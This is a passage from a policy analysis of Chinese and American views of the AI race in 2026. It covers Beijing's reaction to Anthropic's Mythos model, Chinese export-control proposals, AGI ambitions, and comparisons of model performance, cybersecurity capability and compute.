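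The Fudan article says that Chinese progress comes mainly from Chinese innovation, but it acknowledges that the American measures may raise costs and leave a shortage of high-quality training data, which implies some dependence. It predicts that the pressure will speed up Chinese innovation in the long run and recommends building computing power, data and models that China controls. Li Guojie and other scientists had given similar advice about chips after the ZTE ban.

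Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) made the same charge in June, after Anthropic had urged Washington to do more to slow China down. The newspaper had listed 35 Chinese chokepoints in 2018. Its editors may have become more confident since then, but the claim is also convenient for a state newspaper because it gives Chinese readers less reason to be anxious themselves.

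Some companies used the alarm to sell products. Days after the order, Zhou Hongyi, head of the security company Qihoo 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and a strategic asset of the United States. He then presented Tulongfeng, his company's "Chinese version of Mythos". Titcomb (2026), in *China claims to have developed AI ‘cyber nuclear weapon’*, reported that Zhou admitted the new system was weaker than Mythos on its own. Zhou, who had a commercial interest in the comparison, said it matched Mythos when combined with Qihoo's other technology. According to *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), security companies and state universities were also building teams of AI agents and training specialists to work with them.

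### Kimi K3 and Xi's speech in Shanghai

In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models on some tests, as Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) noted. The mood among Chinese developers had already improved. Tang Jie of Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai) had warned at the AGI-Next summit in January that the gap with the United States might be widening, but in June he told Elon Musk that China would have a model as good as Mythos by the end of the year.

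Kimi K3 appeared just before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) contains accounts of the conference by four specialists, three of whom attended. Alvin Graylin found that Chinese laboratories still wanted more advanced chips but had come to treat the shortage as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". The mood was much more fearful in October 2022.

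Their confidence rested partly on American hardware. People in the industry told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that most frontier training still used advanced Nvidia chips, accessed through partners outside China. Moonshot allegedly had access to such chips in Southeast Asia. American officials also suspected Chinese companies of training on American models, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions after Moonshot released Kimi K3. If the suspicions about Moonshot are justified, its success shows only that a Chinese company can come close to the frontier while Americans still sell access to their technology. The Founder Park author was worried about what would happen once that access ended.

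Xi Jinping gave the conference's opening speech for the first time in its nine years. He described openness as the basis of China's approach to AI and promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. The day before the conference opened, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which the Five-Year Plan had mentioned in March, but no major Western democracy joined.

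Xi also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that "artificial intelligence always remains under human control", in the translation in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Triolo called the reference to safety groundbreaking, but Xi had asked the Politburo for much the same systems in April 2025, a year before Anthropic announced Mythos. The speech may have given the subject more prominence, but it is poor evidence that Mythos changed Xi's mind.

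Observers disagreed about how seriously to take Xi's remarks on openness. Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors, saw them as the result of a strategy that had developed since the ZTE ban. In her view, Chinese leaders do not believe a lead of a few months in frontier models will decide anything, so they implicitly reject the idea of an AI arms race. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's founder, thought Xi might just be telling foreigners what they wanted to hear, and compared the speech with Xi's defence of free trade at Davos in 2017. He expected China to keep its best models to itself once they were powerful enough to be useful as weapons.

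These views are compatible, since a government can share models that help a factory or a clinic and still refuse to share one that can break into a power grid. Chinese officials could also be sincere about openness because it required little sacrifice in July 2026, when China did not yet have its own equivalent of Mythos to protect.

### Liang Wenfeng's leaked remarks

Many American experts used to think that neither China's government nor its laboratories were seriously trying to build AGI. The Five-Year Plan, which mentions AGI in one phrase, seemed to confirm this. In May, the month after Anthropic announced Mythos, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to investors at a closed-door meeting. A leaked transcript of his remarks weakened the case that the laboratories were not serious about AGI. According to *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), it showed that Liang was devoted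 to building it.

Liang's leaked remarks to investors seem to roughly match what DeepSeek says openly. Leaked remarks are often more reliable than public ones, but Liang could have had a reason to exaggerate, because investors may pay more for a company with very large ambitions. The economist Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that DeepSeek and Moonshot both give AGI as their goal, and that he thinks Chinese companies are more serious about it than most people believe.

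Chinese laboratories can want to build AGI without fearing the United States. Chorzempa described them as fast followers that expect to benefit from American work on making AI safe and reliable. They do have a reason to worry about Mythos, because a fast follower has to be able to see what the leading company is doing. A Chinese company that uses AI to improve one port or hospital at a time, as Di Dongsheng recommended, has much less to lose if Anthropic keeps its best model private.

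The remarks would be stronger evidence of national policy if the government shared Liang's goal. Graylin reported that the state now owns part of DeepSeek, and that the company's value depends partly on the expectation that the state will support it. But officials may have wanted a stake simply because DeepSeek is famous and its models are cheap. Graylin also found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", which is close to the existing goal of AI Plus. Sheehan told Thompson that China's political leaders, unlike many Americans in the field, do not see each new development as a sign that AGI is near.

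### Officials who saw a possible weapon

In early August, after Kimi K3 and Xi's speech, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were growing more anxious about Mythos, and The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* summarised the report. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said that officials saw models like Mythos as possible offensive weapons and resented Anthropic's refusal to let China use them even for ordinary purposes. Officials were preparing responses, including sanctions and adding American companies to a restricted list, in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, but they had no immediate plans to use these measures. Sanctions would hardly have hurt Anthropic, which does not operate in China.

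Bloomberg also quoted Wu Xinbo, director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University. InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the Bloomberg report, says Wu found China's worry understandable because American AI companies can collect customers' data and share it with the US government or armed forces. A separate article from Fudan University portrayed Anthropic's limits on military use as packaging for its deep ties with the military.

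Wu's worry is different from the one Bloomberg attributed to officials. Anthropic refuses Chinese customers, so it collects fairly little data from Chinese users, though it presumably learns something from the programmers who use Claude unofficially. Mythos, however, could do harm without any Chinese users. Wu's comments therefore support a general distrust of American AI companies more than fear of Mythos in particular.

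According to the August report, some officials were more anxious a few weeks after Kimi K3's success, even though the comparable success of DeepSeek-R1 had made China's leaders more confident. A good Chinese chatbot or coding model evidently did not reassure officials worried about attacks on Chinese banks and power stations.

In September Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, expressed the fear in public. In the internet regulator's journal, he named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He said that some countries and organisations could now find large numbers of weaknesses cheaply, and that this posed serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

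This is far better evidence than an article by a PLA professor, because Chen runs a powerful ministry and put his name to it. But he was also making a case for his own ministry, which would probably gain if the leadership took the threat seriously. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, noted that Chen began his list of six risks with AI "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security", rather than with hacking. Zeng had found the same two fears after ChatGPT came out, one about the United States and one about the party's hold on power.

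Official statements also became angrier. On 30 August Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, set conditions for talks on AI with the United States. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the account demanded proof that American AI companies faced the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits, and "a clear distinction" between real security threats and technological competition. Two weeks later the foreign ministry criticised Amodei's call for Washington to restrain Chinese AI, as ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported.

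Some engineers were angrier than the officials. In January, Justin Lin of Alibaba had said that people in his field could not let themselves be afraid. In September, Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), Irene Zhang found overwhelming support for Liu on Chinese technology forums and sympathetic coverage in prominent media. DeepSeek did not endorse the post or ask Liu to remove it.

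Liu feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for themselves and leave everyone else with weak versions. He distrusted OpenAI as well. He did not write about China's security, but his conclusion resembles that of the strategists. He disliked the race and expected AI to take over much of his own job, but he kept working because other companies would go ahead without him.

### What the government did

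Most of this reaction was talk, but the government also took or considered several measures in the months after Mythos appeared. These measures vary in how firm they were and how closely they can be tied to the model.

| Month in 2026 | Measure | Status | Connection with Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Leading AI staff at private companies need approval to travel abroad | Reportedly in force | Weak, since DeepSeek staff faced similar limits in 2025 |
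| June | The commerce ministry and AI companies discuss limits on foreign access to China's best models | Talks | Plausible, since Washington restricted Anthropic's models that month |
| August | Officials prepare sanctions against American AI companies | Drafts, for use if Washington acts first | Partial, since they also answer threats to Chinese companies |
| September | The internet regulator issues a new AI governance framework, covering AI agents and loss of control | Guidance without legal force | Possible |
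| October | Two ministries propose export controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft | Strongest in the provisions on hacking tools |

Ghosh (2026) reported the travel restrictions for Reuters in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, citing Bloomberg, but Reuters could not confirm them. The restrictions continue an older effort to keep people and companies from leaving China. Chinese regulators had also ordered Meta to give up its purchase of the start-up Manus, and some of Manus's former investors bought it back in August.

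Reuters revealed the June talks on 7 July. According to Nusca's *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (2026), Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part, and the proposed limits covered both open and closed models, including some that the companies had not yet released. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggested that Beijing had seen Washington control access to models like Mythos and wanted to be able to do the same. If so, Chinese planners, who had perhaps borrowed American ideas about how to develop AI in 2017, were now interested in copying American methods of restricting access to it.

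Ten days later, the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin in Shanghai that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models. ChinaTalk's writers noticed that Kimi K3 had been released with no sign of close scrutiny. Graylin suggested three explanations: the laboratories had not heard about the plan, officials were still arguing over it, or the restrictions would be narrower than a general ban on open models.

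The October proposals support the third explanation. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that they covered models, agents and computing clusters. They would apply when a Chinese company deployed a model abroad that contained restricted technology, but not when foreigners used one online. On 22 October a state-linked account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in the same week. The government seems to have wanted the power to block particular models while allowing most to be released abroad.

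The commerce ministry called the proposals routine and said they were not directed at any country. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) partly supports this. The proposals revised an existing catalogue, and 17 of the 40 additions, including solar technology, had nothing to do with AI, so the ministry was not reacting only to Mythos.

The provisions on hacking seem less routine. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the draft would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code and restrict the export of technology for finding software flaws. Mythos was famous for these abilities, and officials had been worrying about them for months. China might have added such rules eventually, once its own models became good enough at hacking, but Mythos very likely led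 it to propose them sooner.

None of the five measures gives Chinese companies more money, chips or researchers to build a rival to Mythos. Some of that work was under way regardless. Semafor's *China’s AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026) reported that ByteDance was developing a competing model, and Triolo expected the government to help decide which chip designers would get new capacity at SMIC. But ByteDance had strong commercial reasons to act, and the Five-Year Plan had promised "unconventional measures" on chips before Beijing knew about Mythos. The government had also settled its main AI policies for 2026 to 2030 a few weeks before it could take Mythos into account, which limits what the model could have changed.

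## How American and other outside accounts of the race compare with Chinese ones

American politicians feared losing their lead in AI to China even as Chinese officials worried about Mythos. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that losing the lead would be a "national security threat", and President Trump said that whoever wins the AI race "wins". Chen (2026) reported both remarks in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article for the state newspaper Global Times.

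Trump's remark is an example of a race narrative, an account that presents AI as a contest between states with one winner. Zeng contrasts Americans' fear of losing this contest with Chinese strategists' concern about catching up. These concerns are compatible, since a leading country can worry about its lead while its rival worries about the gap. But some Americans have claimed that China was already ahead at times when Chinese authors were writing that it was behind, and those claims contradict each other.

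### From the 2017 plan to claims that China had won

American fears of losing an AI race to China began with the 2017 plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as important as the space race. In the same year, Sam Altman told officials from American intelligence agencies that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China, and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch.

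Chinese industry has made similar pitches, including the sensor makers' appeal for state money. American companies have also used the race to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators in 2018 that restricting work on technologies such as face recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones.

Chinese leaders were hearing a less flattering account of China. The 2017 plan listed shortages of chips and researchers alongside its goal of world leadership, and Tan Tieniu told legislators in 2018 that the gap with the leader was "not small". Alarmed Americans seem to have paid more attention to the plan's goals than to the weaknesses it listed.

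American claims became stronger over the next few years. In *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt described China as a full peer competitor in commercial and military AI. Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which warned in 2021 that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". The commission wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and the government to tighten export controls on chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was later one of the officials behind the export controls of October 2022.

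Nicolas Chaillan went further than Schmidt. In October 2021, soon after resigning as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, he told the Financial Times that China had in effect already won. He blamed slow innovation at the Pentagon and the reluctance of companies such as Google to work with it.

PLA authors were writing almost the opposite. They tended to overestimate American military AI, according to CSET's study of articles from 2016 to 2020, and most of those Bresnick read from the next two years thought the United States was ahead. Chaillan and the PLA authors may both have overestimated the other side because they knew more about their own side's problems. Chaillan had seen how slowly the Pentagon adopted software, but he had no such experience of the PLA, whose navy still kept some data on paper. A Chinese naval officer knew about the paper records but learned about American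 programmes largely from official announcements.

Zeng's contrast therefore fits military writers well, but it fits the party's leaders less well, since Singer and Sheehan think many of them believed from about 2020 that China had largely caught up. Americans impressed by Chinese face recognition and research papers were looking at the same achievements as the optimists in Beijing.

### The race for AGI after ChatGPT

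Americans still feared losing the race after ChatGPT showed that their companies led in the kind of AI that now seemed most important. Transformer describes three ideas that became popular in Washington: AGI would come soon, it would arrive suddenly, and the first country to build it would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning lasting dominance. If all three are true, a lead of a few months could determine which country dominates, and the obvious policy is to deny China the chips it would need. But if AGI arrives gradually, or gives its first owner only a temporary advantage, the country that loses the race can probably still catch up.

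Two American essays from 2024 brought this reasoning to a wide audience. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that a group of allied countries develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. In *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and electricity to beat China. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

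Aschenbrenner warned that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI, which implies that it had not yet done so. AI researchers in China gave Benjamin Todd a similar account that year, though unlike Aschenbrenner, they wished Beijing would take AI more seriously.

The closest Chinese counterpart to these essays is Huang and Yao's article on generative AI, in which they also argued that an early lead tends to grow. But they feared a gradual decline, and their account included no point at which one side would win for good.

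The Trump administration still spoke of a race but partly changed what it meant by winning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack". The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan seeks "global dominance" largely through wide adoption of American technology. This is surprisingly close to Di Dongsheng's advice that China get as many countries as possible to use its AI.

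The new definition weakens the case for export controls on chips. Sacks argued it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. But other members of the administration still believe in a decisive victory. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected China to destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities if it built superintelligence first. Sheehan said nuclear security specialists find this very hard to believe.

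Transformer's evidence is mainly about who gained from the race narrative. Palantir and Scale AI, which both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, won large defence contracts. Their financial interest is a reason to treat their claims with caution, but it does not make the claims false. Transformer also listed its own main funder, the foundation Open Philanthropy, among the organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking, so it did not single out only organisations it had no ties to.

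### Whether China is racing for AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. They wrote that most of Beijing's influential advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The government wanted AI to help the economy move away from low-cost exports. They thought there was a real race for AGI, but among American companies.

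Transformer supports this view with evidence from Chinese policy. The government has not made a concerted effort to centralise control of the country's computing power, which a large state AGI programme would probably require. In the *People's Daily*, the NDRC compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, none of which gave permanent control over other countries to the first one to use it. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is also closer in meaning to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds more like a useful tool than a superhuman mind.

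These two articles are not independent, because Transformer's draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. Sheehan, though, reached a similar conclusion separately. He told Thompson that Xi Jinping sees AI as something that helps a huge number of industries. Thompson headed these remarks with the claim that China regards AI as one of many important bets, along with cars and energy. This is a little misleading, since Sheehan also said that AI was now "far and away" the technology Chinese leaders cared about most. That priority does not necessarily mean that their goal is AGI.

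Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks China is running several races at once. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his April 2026 testimony to a congressional committee, Chan (2026) named efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Chinese laboratories pursue efficiency partly through "mixture of experts" designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each piece of text, and partly through quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. American laboratories use such methods too, but Chinese ones depend on them more because they have fewer chips.

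It is less certain that China is winning these other races. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and the robot maker Unitree said it had built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. But Chan acknowledged that Waymo and Tesla lead the world in self-driving technology. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* found that surveys comparing AI use in the two countries contradict one another, so it is unclear whether China has any advantage in spreading AI through its economy.

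Chan did compare China's effort to become self-sufficient in chips to the Manhattan Project. He said that American restrictions on Huawei and then on advanced chips "sent shockwaves through China's party-state system" and made the whole semiconductor supply chain a priority. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 domestic companies supplied nearly 41 per cent. This evidence supports the view that China is most anxious about supplies, though Chan was judging the mood in Beijing from outside.

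Martin Chorzempa disagrees with the usual view of Chinese laboratories. He told Thompson that some now talk on investor calls about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. According to Thompson, Chinese researchers are also publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without human help. Many Americans expect a sudden leap to superintelligence because of these same ideas.

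But Chinese scientists often imagine self-improvement differently. Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, found that they tend to expect human-level AI to develop slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Qian suggests that each country imagines the AI it is best equipped to build, since China has a strong robotics industry and the United States has plenty of chips. If so, Americans who look only for a huge data centre might miss a Chinese attempt to build AGI.

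Much of the dispute is about whether "China" means the government or the companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Loke and Sheehan were mainly describing the government, while Chorzempa was describing companies. Both sides can be right as long as the government does not put its full resources behind the companies' ambitions. The companies are also short of money. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

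It is harder to tell whether the government does not want an AGI race or lacks the resources for one. Chan attributed China's approach to both limited compute and Beijing's priorities. If the shortage of chips is the main reason, Chinese policy could change quickly once Huawei makes enough of them. If Beijing sees AI as something like electricity, it would probably use the extra chips to run more models in factories and hospitals. If the government reserved a large share of the country's compute for one or two laboratories, that would be strong evidence that Chorzempa's view now applied to it too.

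### The official Chinese rejection of the race

China's government says it rejects the idea of an AI race. After Amodei argued that democracies should slow AI only as much as they could without losing their lead over China, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Global Times that containing China was taking up more and more of Washington's attention, at the expense of safety. He said governments should not use AI governance to lock in an existing advantage or hold back other countries.

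Much of this is true. American officials did design the chip controls to slow China down, and Amodei openly wanted to preserve an American lead. Several Western researchers also complain that talk of a race gets in the way of safety rules, and they have no obvious reason to favor Beijing.

The official position leaves out China's own competitive aims, though. The 2017 plan aimed for world leadership in AI, and the 15th Five-Year Plan calls for China to secure the "strategic initiative". Global Times did not mention the PLA, some of whose authors want its weapons to be a generation ahead of everyone else's. In October 2026, the month after Guo's remarks, two ministries proposed Chinese export controls on AI.

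It also leaves out Chinese fear. The day before Global Times wrote about "Washington's growing anxiety", the state security minister, Chen Yixin, had published his warning about American AI and hacking. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that he had also warned that some people might use deepfakes to spread political rumours on a massive scale. Admitting that both governments are afraid would make it harder to present the race as an American invention.

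Chinese state media also follow the gap between Chinese and American models closely. In October 2026 China Daily celebrated a Bloomberg Intelligence report that the best Chinese models were only about 3 per cent behind American ones (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). The gap had been 15 per cent earlier in the year and 9 per cent in May.

### How far apart the two countries were in late 2026

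The 3 per cent figure came after DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model in September. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind in large models before DeepSeek's breakthrough, and was now two to three months behind.

Chinese technology writers were less cheerful about the same weeks. She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, asked whether Moonshot's latest model had saved face for Chinese AI after two quiet months. American companies had released one flagship model after another, while Chinese companies had mostly released cheaper, faster ones. Readers had begun to ask whether Chinese models were finished, and some suspected that they had stalled because American companies had made distillation harder. She Zongming had praised Kimi K3 in July and admitted to having worried about being proved wrong. ABC News noted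 that the model had fallen from third to ninth in the rankings by mid-September.

A careful measurement of the lag has to allow for these swings. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) defines the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model.

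Open-weight models are a reasonable stand-in for Chinese AI because China makes the best ones. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier. Raschka's method slightly overstates how far Moonshot was behind, since customers could use its model online before they could download it. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reports trying it on 23 October, only 52 days after Anthropic reached the same level. The method may also understate the American lead, because laboratories can have better models they have not released.

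China is further behind in cybersecurity, the subject that worried its officials most in 2026. The research group Epoch AI compared models by combining several tests into one score (summarised in Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October, about the same as the best closed models six to seven months earlier. Claude Mythos Preview had scored 165 in April. Epoch AI warned that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

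The British government's AI Security Institute got a similar result from its own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that DeepSeek V4-Pro and the earlier GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Chan told Congress that investigations by CAISI, the American government's testing centre, and others showed Chinese models to be worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules.

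The cybersecurity results suggest that the danger Chinese officials saw in Mythos no longer comes only from American models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser by itself, for about $1,000 each, using published fixes that had not yet reached users. China Daily's 3 per cent figure reflects neither this ability nor the longer gap in cybersecurity.

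Some outside observers think the overall gap is wider. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November, put the American lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and the crackdown on distillation. All these estimates put the United States ahead, whereas Chaillan claimed in 2021 that it had already lost.

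The gap in compute is much larger. Parrack (2026) estimated in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, and Wang put the figure at roughly seven. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, which also gives a ratio of about seven. These estimates are a little below the 10 to 100 times that Justin Lin of Alibaba gave in January. Lin may have been thinking of compute for research, which is especially scarce at Chinese companies.

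Epoch AI has also compared individual data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) calculated the computing power of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from satellite photographs of cooling equipment and estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They put it at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with an uncertainty range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is probably one of the largest in China, but Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

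### One gap in points, months and compute

The size of the American lead depends heavily on the unit of measurement.

| Comparison | China | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, December 2026 | 337 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 368 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 8 per cent, or about three months |
| Cybersecurity score, October 2026 | 160 (GLM-5.3) | 171 (Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra) | 6 per cent, or six to seven months |
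| National AI compute, Parrack's estimate | 1 | 9 | Ninefold |

Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 are 31 points apart in the first row. How many months that represents depends on how quickly the best models are improving. American models went from about 337 to 368 in the 93 days before 3 December, or roughly ten points a month, so 31 points is about three months. If they had improved by only five points a month, the same gap would have been about six months.

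A percentage alone is a poor measure of how far behind a model is. In cybersecurity, the Chinese model was only 6 per cent behind, a smaller gap than in the overall scores, but the gap in time was about twice as long.

AI models tend to improve by a similar amount each time their developers double the compute, and each doubling requires twice as much additional compute as the last. Assuming for simplicity that every doubling adds ten points, nine times as much compute would add about 32 points, because it is a little more than three doublings (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). That is almost exactly the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2. A ninefold advantage in compute could therefore look like a difference of 8 per cent on a chart of scores.

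The compute gap is also much longer than three months. Bogaart and colleagues found that the AI computing capacity added worldwide doubles every nine months. If China's total grew at that rate, it would need more than two years to reach today's American level, and the American total would have grown by then.

The example is simplified, because no laboratory uses all of its country's compute to train one model, and American companies need much of theirs to serve customers. Chinese laboratories also make up for part of the shortage with efficient designs, published American research, distillation and chips rented abroad. These methods help explain how China can be only a few months behind in models but years behind in compute.

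Parrack expects the compute gap to matter more as AI improves. A country with more chips will be able to run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and put more AI workers into its economy and armed forces. If that is right, the gap in scores could widen again even without new American restrictions. But the advantage could shrink if export controls fail, or if China pools its compute while American companies do not pool theirs.

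China's main advantage is electricity, as Singapore's Straits Times argued in November. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, thought China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap. Chan told Congress that China had added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 and had built the equivalent of the entire American grid over four years. For now, though, electricity cannot replace the missing chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Huawei would produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. That exaggerates the gap between the countries, since Nvidia sells chips around the world and Huawei is not China's only chip designer. But even if the shortfall were much smaller, China would have more electricity for data centres than its chips could use.

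## Whether each country's fear of the other speeds up both

On 16 November 2026, three days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The United States already had several times as much AI computing power as China. A security dilemma, in which each government's efforts to protect itself alarm the other, would explain why the United States keeps adding restrictions despite being so far ahead.

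Applied to AI, the argument is that American plans prompt Chinese plans, the Chinese plans prompt American investment and export controls, and the controls prompt China to build its own technology.

### How strong each link is

The evidence that fear of American AI leadership shaped China's 2017 AI plan is mixed. The plan's drafters very likely took some ideas from the White House reports, and two government advisers said that AlphaGo had shaken Chinese politicians. But Chinese ministries, provinces and older plans can explain most of the plan's contents.

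A security dilemma starts with something a state does for its own safety. Of the American events that alarmed Chinese strategists before 2018, only the Third Offset Strategy clearly fits that definition. AlphaGo, like ChatGPT later, was a company's product. Chinese officers could still fear such products, but Washington could not have prevented that fear by changing its defence policy.

Which country seems to have moved first in the AI competition depends on when the account begins. The Oxford thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) notes that some accounts begin with the U.S. Third Offset Strategy, which was itself meant to counter growing Russian and Chinese military power. Kot starts in the 1990s instead.

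The second link is stronger for export controls than for investment. American officials said openly that the October 2022 controls were a response to China's military modernisation. The Commerce Department cited the PLA's use of supercomputers to help design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Some observers suspected an economic motive, and one analyst whom Kot quotes thought the controls would hurt China more than the military concerns justified. Either motive would make the controls a reaction to Chinese progress, though not necessarily to any Chinese plan.

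The 2017 plan's effect was probably less direct. Transformer traces American fears of an AI race to it, and *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* argues that talk of China winning had already motivated the Biden administration's chip restrictions. That argument is plausible, but the paper includes no testimony from the officials who wrote the restrictions.

Most American spending on AI comes from companies that also compete with one another for customers. In *ChatGPT as a security threat*, Zeng argues that DeepSeek's success made Americans anxious and intensified the race. But Leopold Aschenbrenner had already called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, so at least some of the desire to spend more came before that anxiety.

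The evidence is strongest for the third link, because Chinese scientists and leaders said repeatedly after 2018 that American restrictions had made self-reliance urgent. In November 2026, treasury secretary Scott Bessent also said that Chinese customers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could buy with a licence, while China tried to develop its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If so, the drive for self-reliance now leads China to pass up chips that it is allowed to buy. But Bessent was defending the restrictions, and buyers may also have worried that Washington would withdraw the licences.

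Selling chips to China can encourage self-reliance too. openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* reports that US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of selling chips to China to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". In China the remark evoked the Opium Wars. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude from it that buying American chips was as risky as being refused them.

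The process can repeat only if Chinese self-reliance also worries the United States. Bessent gave some evidence of this too when he said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

### Telling civilian from military AI

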